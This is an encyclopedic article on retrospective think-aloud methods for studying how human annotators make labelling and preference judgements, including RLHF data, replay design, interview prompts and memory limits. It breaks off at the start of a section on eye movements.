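# Retrospective think-aloud in labelling and annotation studies

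## What a label leaves out and how think-aloud methods try to recover it

Retrospective think-aloud is a research method in which a person does a task in silence and then describes what they were thinking, usually while watching a recording of their session. It comes from psychology and education research, and software designers use it to learn where people get stuck. Researchers have begun to apply it to annotation, the work of assigning labels, ratings or preferences to items of data. People who run annotation projects normally keep only the label, with no record of how the annotator chose it, and researchers use the method to try to recover some of that information.

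### One label, several reasons

In a preference comparison, a common task for annotators today, the annotator reads two AI responses to the same prompt and says which is better, or that neither is. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a user asks for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. Response A mentions mayonnaise and mustard, then discusses using mayonnaise as a weapon. Response B suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The annotator had to pick the more helpful response and picked A.

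Many thoughts could have led the annotator to choose A. Perhaps they checked the suggestions against what they know of cooking and decided that mustard belongs in a burger and a marinade does not. Perhaps they liked the chatty tone, or took the longer answer for the fuller one. After each choice, de Langis and colleagues asked for a reason, with five options: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful, or other. "More helpful" fits all of these explanations and only repeats the instruction. The team also blurred the text so that annotators had to uncover it with the mouse, which recorded where each person read. This annotator lingered on the line about weapons, but the record would look the same whether they were amused or disbelieving.

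In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train a chatbot on people's judgements, annotators compare pairs of responses and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its responses score highly with the reward model. In the usual formulation, the reward model gives each response a score r and puts the probability that an annotator prefers A to B at 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))). Training on a label "A" therefore raises r(A) relative to r(B). The formula doesn't include the annotator's reason, so the model learns to reward whichever features tend to accompany preferred responses, whether or not anyone chose a response because of them. Developers also use such comparisons to evaluate finished models, so a finding that one model is better than another doesn't show why annotators preferred its responses.

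Annotators' preferences are associated with features that nobody asked them about. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, re-analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people first stated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and safety and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. Length, formatting and refusal language were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as computed proxies for the qualities in the survey. The size of such effects varies. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest preference for longer responses and a slight one for warmer tone, but no single feature explained much. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that annotators in some datasets favour politeness, while those in general chatbot-arena data do not appear to. Common errors in preference data, according to *Deep Reinforcement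 Learning* (2026), include mistaking length for helpfulness and preferring fluent answers that are wrong.

These findings describe averages over many labels. Longer answers may also contain more information, so even a strong association between labels and answer length doesn't show what any one annotator was responding to.

Studies that collect explanations get closer to the individual judgement, though the best of them use a different task, natural language inference, in which an annotator decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorted annotators' written explanations for such labels into eight categories of reasoning and measured how much the categories overlapped, with 1 meaning identical reasoning. On items where four annotators all gave the same label, the average overlap was 0.76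 in one dataset and 0.62 in another. In the second dataset, the overlap was 0.54 even on items where the annotators had used three different labels, so agreement on the label was a weak guide to agreement on the reason.

The same person can also give different reasons for the same label. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) had the same annotators judge statements first against a text and then against a picture. Of 850 pairs of explanations, 234 kept both the label and the reason, and 157 kept the label but changed the reason. The researchers selected these items because the pattern of disagreement shifted between text and picture, so the proportion can't be taken as a general rate. Preference comparisons offer more grounds for choosing than logical inference questions do, so the reasons would probably vary at least as much, but neither study measured this.

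### When there may be no preference behind the answer

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, question whether every label has a reason behind it, as this section has so far assumed. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and the team asks how much human feedback (the labels, ratings and comparisons that developers use to train or evaluate models) consists of such answers. They distinguish four kinds of annotator response and illustrate them with cases from PRISM in which one annotator rated an identical model response to the same prompt more than once, on a scale from 1 to 100.

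| Kind of response | What lies behind the rating | Example from PRISM | Cases out of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No view; the annotator answers because the task demands it | "Hello", answered with a friendly greeting: 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A view put together on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
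| Measurement artifact | A misreading of the item or the task | A response that only repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps not yet settled | Agreement with a remark about people who lead insurrections: 63 and 85 | 1 |

The counts in the last column need careful reading because the team coded only cases in which the two scores differed by at least 15 points. This excluded stable preferences, so the single genuine case doesn't show how rare genuine preferences are. The coders also decided that nobody could plausibly hold a preference about a greeting, and so classed all 18 inconsistencies on generic content as non-attitudes. The team acknowledges that it cannot observe what the annotators thought. PRISM participants rated up to four models' answers side by side, so someone might have given a plain greeting 10 next to a livelier one and 100 next to a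 broken one, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish this from a non-attitude.

To estimate how widespread inconsistent ratings are, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts rated by the same annotator and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were 15 or more points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts are, 240 of 673 (35.7%) were. Both figures are uncertain. In an appendix, they apply the same similarity threshold to a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs and find that about 55% are inconsistent. In PluriHarms, only three of the seven prompt pairs make the same request in different words. In the other four, one prompt is worse than the other, so a gap in the scores may be justified. On the three equivalent pairs, 70.8% of the ratings agreed to within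 15 points and 16.7% differed by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

Both datasets consist of ratings on a scale, and the team acknowledges that choosing between two concrete responses may be easier to do consistently. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this. Ten people repeated 75 preference comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers, and favoured the same response 68.0% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Slight preferences were less stable, and the researchers dropped them from their later tests.

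Unstable answers can change a dataset's labels. Ghafouri and colleagues scored each PluriHarms annotator by how much their ratings varied within one theme of harm, relative to how much that person's ratings varied over random sets of prompts. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. When the team removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict of harmful or harmless flipped for 18.6% of prompts. In a simulation with panels of five, described in an appendix, 17 prompts flip if only the more consistent half votes, and 11 if only the less consistent half does. However, prompts on one theme differ in severity, and an annotator who carefully separates the mild from the severe will vary more than one who marks everything high, so some of the measured inconsistency may be good judgement. The team leaves open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators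 would improve a trained model.

The paper's most important point for think-aloud research is that perfectly consistent annotators can still disagree because they interpret the instructions differently. Suppose one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and a third takes it to mean that the user can act on the answer. If each always applies their own meaning, all three could score 100% on a consistency check, which computes the share of repeated items on which an annotator gives the same answer. Their labels would still disagree, and the disagreement would look like a difference in values when it is a difference in how they read one word. A real difference in values might justify training models that suit different people, whereas a difference in interpretation calls for better instructions. Re-testing can't distinguish the two, so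 Ghafouri and colleagues point to statistical comparisons of how groups respond to the same item, and to interviews in which annotators explain how they interpret the criteria and reach their judgements. For the most thorough kind of dataset check, they recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators.

### Two ways of thinking aloud

Think-aloud methods are related to those interviews but stay closer to the particular judgement. In a concurrent think-aloud, the annotator speaks their thoughts while comparing the responses. In a retrospective think-aloud, the annotator compares the responses in silence and describes their thoughts afterwards. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980), on which most later work builds, classes a report as concurrent if the person gives it while still attending to the information, and as retrospective if the question concerns thinking that is already over.

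Thinking aloud during a comparison may change how annotators make it, a problem researchers call reactivity. Retrospective think-aloud cannot alter a choice already made, but it depends on memory.

*What Is Going Through Your Mind?* (Güss, 2018) gives an invented example of what either think-aloud method might reveal. Three people strongly disagree with the survey statement that they are saving enough for a comfortable retirement. The German respondent is thinking of the state pension, the Indian respondent of four children who will provide, and the Filipino respondent of how hopeless it is to save enough. Their answers are identical, but a researcher who heard their thoughts would rewrite the question.

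Other ways of asking annotators for their reasons resemble retrospective think-aloud but yield different information. A written rationale is a justification that the annotator attaches to a label, such as the multiple-choice reason in the beef-patty example or the optional notes in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. It gives a reason for the label but usually leaves out how the annotator reached it, including what they read first, what they nearly chose and where they changed their mind. It also tends to use the form's wording. PRISM participants rated how far each of seven qualities had led them to choose a response, and Chen and colleagues found that these reasons matched the qualities people perceived in the response more closely than the measurable features of its text. Someone who reports choosing an answer because it was helpful may be describing their impression correctly without knowing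 that the answer's length contributed to it.

An ordinary interview asks broader questions, such as how the annotator generally decides or what they look for in a good answer. Ericsson and Simon were wary of questions like "How did you do these tasks?", because a person can answer with a plausible general theory without recalling any particular trial. In their problem-solving example, a person who says yes when asked whether they used subgoals gives poor evidence that they did, since many people would say so anyway. If the person immediately names a specific subgoal that suits the problem and matches other evidence of what they did, it is much harder to explain the answer without supposing that they remember it. Likewise, an annotator's statement "I stopped at the date in the second paragraph because I thought it was wrong" is better evidence than "I always check the facts", because it refers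 to a specific event that a recording might confirm.

Interviewers also steer the people they question. Güss cites the psychologist Alexander Luria, who asked a villager in Central Asia whether cotton could grow in cold, damp England, given that it needs heat. The man said he did not know, and Luria urged him to think about it and then to go by what he had just heard. The exchange shows something of how the man reasoned, but by the end he was partly responding to Luria's prompting.

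### Variants of the retrospective method

Hertzum (2024) describes the main variants of thinking aloud in *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests*, a review that pools 29 studies of people trying out software and other products. A researcher who chooses the retrospective form must then make three more decisions.

One design choice in retrospective think-aloud is whether to give participants a memory aid. In free recall, participants rely on memory alone. In cued recall, they watch a replay, most often a video of their own session, sometimes with their eye movements drawn over it. In a labelling study, researchers can reconstruct the replay from the interaction log, the timestamped record of clicks, scrolling, pauses and choices in the interface.

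Researchers must also decide when to ask. They normally ask straight after the task, in case participants forget. One usability experiment in Hertzum's review compared this with a delay of 24 hours and found no difference in how long people talked or in how useful designers found the results, but it did not test whether the accounts were accurate. A second experiment compared asking after every task with asking once at the end of the session. Participants who had to speak after every task worked more slowly, made more errors and gave more explanations. A preference comparison is much shorter than a typical usability task, and an annotator may do dozens in a sitting, so the numbers will not transfer directly, but explaining one comparison may still affect how the annotator approaches the next.

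The last choice is what participants may talk about. In the classic form, they report only the thoughts that went through their heads, and the researcher says little beyond "keep talking". In the relaxed form, they may also give explanations, opinions and reactions, and the researcher may ask for them. Hertzum notes that participants in studies meant to use the classic form offer explanations and redesign ideas anyway, and that several published studies describe their instructions too vaguely for a reader to tell which form they used. Annotators may find the classic form even harder to follow, since labelling guidelines often teach them to justify their choices.

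### Three levels of verbalisation

The distinction between classic and relaxed think-aloud is based on Ericsson and Simon's scheme, which sorts spoken reports by how much mental work a person does between having a thought and saying it.

At Level 1, the thought is already in words, and the person says them aloud. For example, an annotator reads in Response A that a treaty dates from 1815, thinks "no, 1814", and says those words aloud.

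At Level 2, the thought is not in words, so the person has to translate it. An annotator who sees one response as a dense grey block and the other as a tidy list puts that visual impression into words as "that one's a wall of text". Translation takes time, but on Ericsson and Simon's account it adds nothing to what the person was attending to.

Level 3 covers reports that need further processing. The researcher may ask for a particular type of thought, such as every factual error the annotator notices, so the annotator must keep checking their thoughts against the request. Ericsson and Simon's example is drivers who have to call out every traffic hazard they see. The researcher may also ask "why did you prefer A?", and an annotator who had not already thought of a reason has to work one out.

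Ericsson and Simon held that verbalising at Levels 1 and 2 may slow thinking but doesn't change its course, while Level 3 can. An annotator who has to explain their thinking during a concurrent session may look for errors they would otherwise have passed over, and choose the other response as a result. In a retrospective session, explaining can't change the label because it has already been chosen, but reflections that first occur to the annotator during the replay can get mixed into their account of what they thought at the time. Knowing that questions are coming can also affect the silent stage, because annotators may deliberately memorise what they do.

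This makes it hard to find out why annotators choose as they do. "Why" is the standard Level 3 question. An annotator who thought "the date is wrong, so B" can report that reason at Level 1, because the reason was itself a thought. An annotator who just liked A has no such thought to report. On Ericsson and Simon's theory, people can recall what they attended to but must infer the rest, so any reason this annotator gives will be an inference.

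### Where the method came from

In the late nineteenth century Wilhelm Wundt, the founder of experimental psychology, asked people in his laboratory to observe and describe their inner experience. Behaviourists, who dominated the field in the following decades, rejected such introspection as unscientific; in 1923 Karl Lashley accepted it only as a "preliminary survey" to be followed by objective measurement. In the early 1950s the education researcher Benjamin Bloom played recordings of classes back to students and asked what they had been thinking at the time. The replay used in retrospective think-aloud derives from this procedure, which is called stimulated recall. As behaviourism declined, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had people think aloud while solving problems and used the transcripts to build a computer program, the General Problem Solver. By the 1980s Ericsson and Simon had developed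 the practice into a method with rules, called protocol analysis. One of its best-known results came from the retrospective reports of a student who had trained himself to repeat 80 digits, where most people manage about seven. He was a runner, and his reports showed that he stored the digits as race times, with 351 as a mile in 3 minutes 51 seconds. Usability testers adopted thinking aloud in the same decade, and surveys cited by Hertzum show that they have mostly kept to the concurrent form, partly because the retrospective form takes longer. Annotation researchers adopted thinking aloud late, but *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) used the retrospective form with a replay on preference comparisons.

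## How a session is recorded, replayed and narrated

Annotation researchers have no agreed protocol for retrospective think-aloud, so they borrow from classroom research, usability testing and studies of doctors reading medical images. The steps are much the same in all three fields, from choosing the items to transcribing what the participant says.

### Choosing items and training annotators

Narration takes much longer than the task, so the researcher has to select a small sample from a large pool of items. In *From Wellbeing to Social Media and Back*, a study of phone use, participants took about 30 to 45 minutes to talk through ten minutes of video.

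The sample should include easy items as well as hard ones. Yoon, Boutis and colleagues (2020), in *A think-aloud study to inform the design of radiograph interpretation practice*, asked seven medical students and four physicians with radiology training to look for fractures in X-rays of children's elbows. Each block of four cases contained one easy and one difficult normal elbow, and one easy and one difficult abnormal elbow. The team knew each X-ray's difficulty from earlier testing and gave the students an easier set than the physicians, so that neither group would find the cases far too easy or far too hard. A preference study could similarly mix pairs on which earlier annotators agreed with pairs on which they split. A researcher who picks only the disputed pairs will hear a lot of deliberation and may wrongly conclude that annotators always deliberate.

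It also helps if the items differ from one another. Ericsson and Simon expected people who do several similar tasks in a row to describe what they generally do, because memories of the individual tasks become hard to tell apart. Ten consecutive medical questions would make this more likely.

Annotators need practice at narrating as well as labelling. Yoon and colleagues began with warm-up tasks, such as an arithmetic question, and then had each participant work through two practice X-rays. *PERSONAJUDGE* used ten tutorial items, which let the researchers check that annotators had understood the procedure. In *Practices and Challenges of Using Think-Aloud Protocols in Industry*, a 2018 survey, 61% of the 169 usability practitioners who used either form of think-aloud almost never ran a practice session.

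Training can also bias an annotator's later account if the researcher demonstrates with a labelling item. An annotator who hears an example account about checking facts learns that the researcher wants to hear about this, and may report it later. An arithmetic problem is a safer demonstration because it shares almost no vocabulary with the labelling guidelines.

### Labelling in silence and recording it

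The annotator then labels the items at their own pace, and nobody asks them questions. They should save each label before they talk about it. Yoon and colleagues asked for a retrospective report after each diagnosis but before the participant pressed "Submit", so a participant could have revised the diagnosis while explaining it. Their participants had also thought aloud during the case, so they were explaining it for the second time. The team revealed the correct diagnosis only after the report. A labelling study should also withhold any feedback until then, because an annotator who already knows that colleagues disagreed will find it hard to describe the judgement without defending it.

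The following example is invented. A user who takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. Response A is short and ends by saying that a few days of ibuprofen is fine for most people. Response B warns that the combination can raise blood pressure and harm the kidneys, and suggests asking a pharmacist. The annotator reads A for 12 seconds and B for 20, goes back to A's last line, and picks B at 48 seconds. The interaction log might look like this:

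| Time | Logged event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | Item opens, with the pointer over the user's question |
| 0:03 | Pointer moves to Response A |
| 0:15 | Pointer moves to Response B |
| 0:35 | Annotator scrolls back to the end of Response A |
| 0:36 | Pointer stops on A's last line |
| 0:43 | Pointer moves to the choice buttons |
| 0:48 | Annotator clicks "B is better" |

In the example, the annotator is reading wherever the pointer is, but people often leave the pointer in one place while they read somewhere else, so a real log may not show what they were reading. Logs can also omit whatever happens outside the labelling page. If the annotator had opened another tab to look up lisinopril, this log would show only a long wait.

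Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension that works on any site to record sessions for *TEC* (Trial-and-Error Collection), a dataset of people answering questions by searching the web. The extension stores a replayable copy of each page, a timestamped list of clicks, key presses and other events, and the continuous position of the mouse and the scroll bar. To protect privacy, it runs only during the task and leaves out password fields, and participants worked in a separate browser profile with none of their own data in it.

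### Four kinds of replay

Replays differ in how much of the session they bring back and in what they cost to set up.

| Replay | What the annotator sees of the ibuprofen comparison | What the researcher needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen video | The whole screen, with the pointer returning to the end of A | Screen-recording software and storage for large files | Very little moves while the annotator is reading |
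| Reconstruction from the interaction log | The same page, rebuilt, with the pointer, scrolling and clicks | An interface or browser extension that logs events and saves the page | Anything missing from the log is missing from the replay |
| Gaze overlay | A marker moving over the words the annotator looked at | An eye tracker, set up for each person, plus a screen recording | Difficult to run with annotators who work from home |
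| Item and chosen label only | The question, both responses and the choice of B | The saved item and label | The annotator can reread the responses and build a new case for B |

Screen video is the simplest recording to arrange. *The productive processing of formulaic sequences by second language learners in writing* recorded students' screens with Camtasia, an ordinary commercial program, and played the recording back when they had finished writing. A writer's screen changes with every keystroke, but an annotator comparing two responses mostly reads. Willis and McDonald (2016), in *Retrospective protocols in usability testing*, discuss an earlier website test in which retrospective accounts were less productive than expected, and note that a video of someone reading offers few cues to memory. A screen video of the 20 seconds that the invented annotator spends on Response B might show a motionless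 page.

A reconstruction of the session has the same weakness but takes less storage space. Zhang and colleagues used rrweb, software that saves a page's layout and each later change to it, so a computer can redraw the session without stored images of the screen. The researcher can also search the saved data for the exact times of events, such as every return to a response already read.

A gaze overlay shows where the annotator looked while reading. *EYE-ECG*, a study of students learning to interpret heart traces, recommends it for very short tasks, because an expert reads a trace in five to ten seconds and has no time to speak meanwhile. Some single-label tasks, such as marking a comment as spam, are about that quick. Researchers without an eye tracker could blur the text, as de Langis and colleagues did, so that the mouse record also shows what the annotator uncovered, though this makes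 reading less natural.

A richer replay doesn't necessarily improve recall, and it can suggest things to annotators that they missed while labelling. Fourteen of Willis and McDonald's 24 participants said they had spotted things in the video that they had missed during the task. One simple precaution is to ask people what they remember before starting the video, as *From Wellbeing to Social Media and Back* did. A labelling study could show the annotator the item and the chosen label, take a short account, and then run the replay. Anything the annotator adds in the second account may be a recovered memory or a new observation, but the replay can't have influenced the first account.

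### What to ask

Willis and McDonald's instruction is a good model for the classic form. As the video played, participants were to "recall the thoughts you had when you completed each task" and say them out loud. The researcher told them she would remind them to keep talking if they fell silent, and asked no other questions.

In stimulated recall, the usual prompt at a pause is "What were you thinking here?" or a close variant. Edwards-Leis, in *Variations to Stimulated Recall Protocols to Enhance Student Reflection*, follows a guide by the language researchers Gass and Mackey, who advise the interviewer to accept "I can't remember" and not go "fishing" for a better answer. This advice fits poorly with reminders to keep talking. Silence during a task usually means that the person has stopped reporting thoughts they are having, but during a replay it may mean that they have no memory to report,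 and a reminder could push them to make something up or describe the screen. In Willis and McDonald's study, about 35% of what participants said described their own actions, and 20% explained them.

Here is an invented account from the ibuprofen annotator, given over the replay in response to "What were you thinking here?":

> "I read A and thought, okay, fine, nice and short. Then B said it can be bad for your kidneys with that drug, and I wondered if A had said that too, so I went back to the end. It just said a few days is fine for most people. Then, I don't know what I was thinking. And I picked B. B's easier to read as well, looking at it now."

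Edwards-Leis separates "there and then" reports, which describe thoughts from the original event, from "here and now" explanations, which occur to people during the interview. The annotator's recollection of wondering about A is a "there and then" report, and the scroll at 0:35 fits it. The remark that B is easier to read is a "here and now" observation, as the annotator makes clear. The annotator said "I don't know what I was thinking" about the five seconds before the click, which is presumably when they settled on B. The account therefore describes how the annotator compared the two responses on one point, but not how much that point counted in the choice.

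If asked "Why did you choose B?", the annotator would probably have filled the gap in their account with an answer such as "because B was safer", which is sensible and may be true. But they had just said that they couldn't recall the moment of choosing, so the answer would have been an inference from the evidence on the screen, which a colleague who had never seen the session could also have made.

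"Why" questions are nevertheless common. The study of students' writing mixed "What were you thinking at that moment?" with "Why did you make this change?" and "Why did you pause here?" The last question assumes that the pause was related to the writing, which may not be true. In the survey of usability practitioners, 78% questioned participants during think-aloud sessions, and only 7% asked just for the thoughts that came naturally to mind. Testers who want to improve a product have good reason to ask for opinions. For a researcher who wants to know how an annotator reached a label, it is safer to collect the whole account first, then ask "why" at the end and mark the answers as a separate kind of evidence.

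Leading questions are worse because they suggest the answer. If the researcher asks "Were you worried about the kidneys?", a yes is almost no evidence that the annotator was, since the annotator can see the warning and that the researcher cares about it. Interruptions have a similar but milder effect. If the annotator says "I wondered if A had said that too" and the researcher breaks in to ask about medical accuracy, the annotator may never mention going back to A's last line.

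Fixed answer boxes build the question into the form. If annotators have to tick "accuracy", "safety" or "clarity", the data will be tidy, but the ibuprofen account would be reduced to "safety" and lose the return to A. The three headings in *PERSONAJUDGE* (understanding the conversation, evaluating the responses, making the judgement) are less restrictive, but they still prompt annotators to describe three stages even if they went through only one. An open account followed by boxes keeps more detail, and the researcher can check whether the two agree.

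The plain prompt sometimes gets very few answers. When Edwards-Leis interviewed four primary-school pupils about a robotics lesson, they often said they had no thoughts to report. In the next round she asked "What were you doing?" before asking what they had been thinking. Each pupil gave 9% to 43% more usable answers and at least 57% fewer blank ones. The second round covered a different lesson and the children had already been interviewed once, so the new question may not be the only cause of the improvement. Asking it seems harmless in a labelling study, because the annotator can answer from the replay ("I was going back to A") without having to give a reason.

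### Who should control the pause button

A 48-second replay leaves little time to talk, so someone has to pause it. In *Video stimulated recall*, Anderson and Gordon let the participant decide when. Gordon, who had just taught a lesson, watched clips of it and paused whenever he could recall what he had been thinking. They suggest that this reduces the pressure to come up with a memory on demand. It was a small pilot in which the participant was one of the researchers, but the reasoning is plausible, because when the researcher pauses the video, the annotator has to say something about that moment.

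Participants who control the pauses stop where they have something to say, and may pass over moments the researcher cares about. In *Orchestrating gameplay in Dutch physical education*, teachers paused the video of their own lesson whenever they had made a game easier or harder, and the researcher followed a written manual to stop it at changes they had missed. Edwards-Leis also used both kinds of pause, citing earlier work with teacher-librarians in which shared control was more likely to bring out a thorough account.

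Shared control would also suit labelling, provided the annotator goes first and the researcher follows written rules. The manual might tell the researcher to pause the replay wherever the annotator returned to a response they had already read, or waited five seconds or more before making a choice. In the ibuprofen replay, the annotator might pause at 0:35 and the researcher at 0:43. The rules should apply to every label, including those the researcher agrees with. Otherwise, annotators will work out that a pause means a mistake and start justifying themselves.

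### After each item, each batch or the whole session

In an experiment described in Hertzum's review, Willis and McDonald compared narrating after every task with narrating once at the end. Each of the 24 participants did six tasks on each of two museum websites, narrating after every task on one site and only at the end on the other. The median participant explained 12.5 of their actions when narrating after every task and 8.5 when narrating at the end. Fifteen participants preferred narrating after every task, mostly because it made remembering easier, and seven preferred narrating at the end. Fifteen also said that they had generalised across tasks when they spoke only at the end, and one participant could no longer tell where one question finished and the next began. The six tasks were varied and took about two minutes each, so forty short comparisons would probably be much harder to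 tell apart.

Narrating after every task causes a different problem, because watching the replay can affect later tasks. Three participants noticed something in the replay that helped them with a later task. In labelling, an annotator who has just watched themselves look for a kidney warning is likely to look for warnings in the next medical item, and the label for that item will partly reflect the narration. Knowing that they will have to narrate can also change how people work. Willis and McDonald suggest using the method perhaps only once in a session, and telling the participant about it only after the task is finished.

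Narrating in batches is a compromise in which the annotator labels perhaps five or ten items in silence, then narrates some or all of them before moving on. The annotator has only a few items to keep apart at a time, and narration cannot influence the labels in the first batch. It can influence labels in later batches, so a project that needs labels unaffected by narration could collect accounts only for the last batch of the day. The best batch size is a guess for now, and depends on how alike the items are and how long each takes.

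### Transcription

The transcriber should turn the audio recording into text that the researcher can line up with the log. Pauses make this harder. If the annotator pauses the replay at 0:35 and talks for half a minute, the audio keeps running while the replay stays at 0:35. The software therefore needs to log every pause and restart, and the transcript should give the replay time for each remark. Without the replay time, a reader who can't see the screen can't tell what "that line" or "this one" refers to.

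The transcript also needs to keep the hesitations and the researcher's words. A tidied version of the ibuprofen account might drop "looking at it now" as filler, which would make an observation from the replay read as a reason for the original choice. The researcher's wording matters because "I was checking the kidneys" is stronger evidence when it answers "What were you thinking here?" than when it answers "Were you checking the kidneys?"

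Participants may give fuller accounts if they can narrate in their first language. In *How do EFL learners process oral tasks with different complexity*, a study of people learning English as a foreign language, participants could describe their thoughts in their mother tongue. Postgraduates transcribed the recordings, and the transcripts were then checked one by one. The same option might help annotators who label English text as a second language, since they may have done some of their thinking in another one.

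Researchers often don't report in detail how sessions were recorded, replayed and narrated. *Getting under the skin of the primary care consultation* (Paskins, McHugh and Hassell, 2014) reviewed 28 publications in which doctors or patients watched videos of their own appointments. Many described the procedure in too little detail for the reviewers to judge how it had affected the findings. A labelling study could report its instructions, prompts, pausing rules and the delay before narration on one page.

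### A replay built into data collection

Researchers run most of these procedures as small studies alongside the main work. In *Augmented Test Collections*, a proposal without results, Hasler, Halvey and Villa (2015) suggested making the accounts part of the dataset. Their proposal concerned relevance judges, the annotators who decide whether a document answers a search request and whose labels are used to test search engines. The researchers planned to play judges' decisions back to them, have them talk through the process, and attach what they said to each label. They would start in the laboratory and later try crowdsourcing.

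*TEC* puts a related idea into practice at some scale, though the task is web search and the accounts concern errors. Zhang and colleagues recruited 46 people, mostly university students, to answer 58 factual questions that an earlier AI system had got wrong. Each participant first practised on four tutorial questions. The main task then ran as a loop:

1. The participant rates how familiar and difficult the question seems and says how they plan to search.
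2. They browse while the extension records, and mark passages that support their answer.
3. They submit the answer, with a rating of their confidence.
4. A language model, GPT-4o, compares it with the known answer.
5. If it is wrong, the participant reviews a replay of their own browsing, fills in a form about what went wrong and what to do next, and returns to step 2.

The form asks participants to choose causes and remedies from set categories and rank them by priority, and it has room for free-text notes. Participants could give up on a question after five failed attempts. The dataset holds 5,370 attempts across 41,229 web pages, and 2,946 of the attempts include one of these reflections. The 2,156 correct answers led to a different form, about how hard the question had been and which paths had not helped, and the 268 abandoned questions led to one about why the participant gave up.

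Zhang and colleagues found that the remedies participants planned depended on their diagnosis. Those who blamed the format of their answer planned to correct the format 57% of the time, while those who blamed an ineffective search split mainly between searching better (32%) and reading more deeply (34%). Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence of real diagnosis rather than blind repetition. The form probably contributes to the pattern, since "format error" and "correct format" are an obvious match.

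The timing also affects the reflections, because participants watch the replay knowing that their answer was wrong and use the form to explain the failure. This suits a dataset about how people recover from errors, but the explanations don't separate hindsight from what the person was thinking while they browsed. To collect ordinary retrospective accounts with the same software, a researcher would have to start the replay before the verdict and replace the form with an open question.

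Preference comparisons usually have no correct answer, so a project cannot choose which items to replay by looking for errors. If it replayed items on which an annotator disagreed with others, annotators would soon realise that a replay meant they were in the minority. Choosing items at random, or by a pattern in the log such as a return to a response already read, would avoid this.

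## What people can remember of a judgement

A replay can help an annotator recall a thought only if the annotator had that thought and kept some trace of it. Ericsson and Simon's simple model of memory helps researchers work out when this is likely. It implies that people can recall some parts of a judgement soon afterwards, but that no replay will help them recall others. Most of the evidence comes from puzzles, mental arithmetic and website tests, so applying it to labelling takes some care.

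### From attention to a later report

The model has three kinds of memory. Sensory memory briefly holds what a person sees or hears. Short-term memory holds whatever the person is attending to, and Ericsson and Simon tentatively put its capacity at four familiar patterns, or chunks. Long-term memory has a far larger capacity and is more or less permanent, but people are slow to add to it and to find things in it.

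Suppose an annotator reads in Response A that a bridge opened in 1937. Recognising the words and the number takes perhaps a tenth of a second, and only the result reaches short-term memory. While attending to the date, the annotator may remember reading 1933 somewhere. An association like this takes at least several hundred milliseconds, and the annotator can be aware of its intermediate steps. If they had been asked to think aloud, they could say "I thought it was 1933" at that moment.

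Then the annotator reads on, and the next few sentences push the date out of short-term memory. The annotator can report the thought later only if they have already linked it to enough other things to fix it in long-term memory, which Ericsson and Simon estimate takes 8 to 10 seconds for each new chunk. When the researcher asks, the annotator has to retrieve the thought using whatever the question and the replay bring to mind. If the researcher asks immediately, the annotator's last few thoughts are still in short-term memory and may lead back to earlier ones.

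By these figures, an annotator who did nothing but memorise could store about five or six new chunks in 48 seconds, the length of the ibuprofen comparison. A real annotator spends most of that time reading. This rough calculation suggests that nobody remembers every step of a comparison between two long responses.

On this model, an account can leave something out because the annotator never attended to it, had it in mind but did not mention it, or did not store it in memory or cannot retrieve it. An account can also include things that did not happen, because a vague cue may bring back a similar event or the annotator may fill a gap by inference. Ericsson and Simon regard omissions as the lesser problem, and quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a protocol is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". An annotator who never mentions the bridge's date may still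 have noticed it.

### What annotators should be able to report

Ericsson and Simon use arithmetic to illustrate the limits of what people can report. Most adults know that 3 plus 4 is 7 without working it out, so they have no intermediate step to report. To multiply 17 by 45 in their heads, they have to attend to partial results such as 315, which they could report.

Practice moves tasks from the second kind towards the first. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, which makes it run perhaps ten times faster but hides its intermediate results. In a 1935 experiment they discuss, people solved a long series of anagrams that all used the same simple rearrangement of letters. When an anagram had two solutions, they picked the one that fitted the pattern but did not report noticing any pattern. When the rearrangement was more complicated, they noticed it. In a 1966 experiment,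 people who practised a list of paired items for ten more trials after mastering it were less likely to report the linking words that had helped them learn it.

The table applies the model to a preference comparison, with invented examples.

| What happens during the comparison | What the annotator attends to | What they could report later |
|---|---|---|
| They see at a glance that B is a bulleted list | That it is a list | "B was a list", but not how they recognised it |
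| They work out whether a recipe's quantities add up | The partial sums and the result | The check and perhaps some of its steps, if they stored them |
| They take an instant liking to A | The liking | "I liked A", but not what caused the liking |
| They run a safety check they have done a thousand times | Often only the outcome | "It was fine", with little about what they checked |
| A phone buzzes and they lose their place | What they were reading before and after | A patchy account of the interruption |

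The third row is the difficult one for research on human feedback. A friendly tone or a longer answer can influence annotators who never attended to it, and even a replay cannot recover that influence.

### Checking accounts against eye movements

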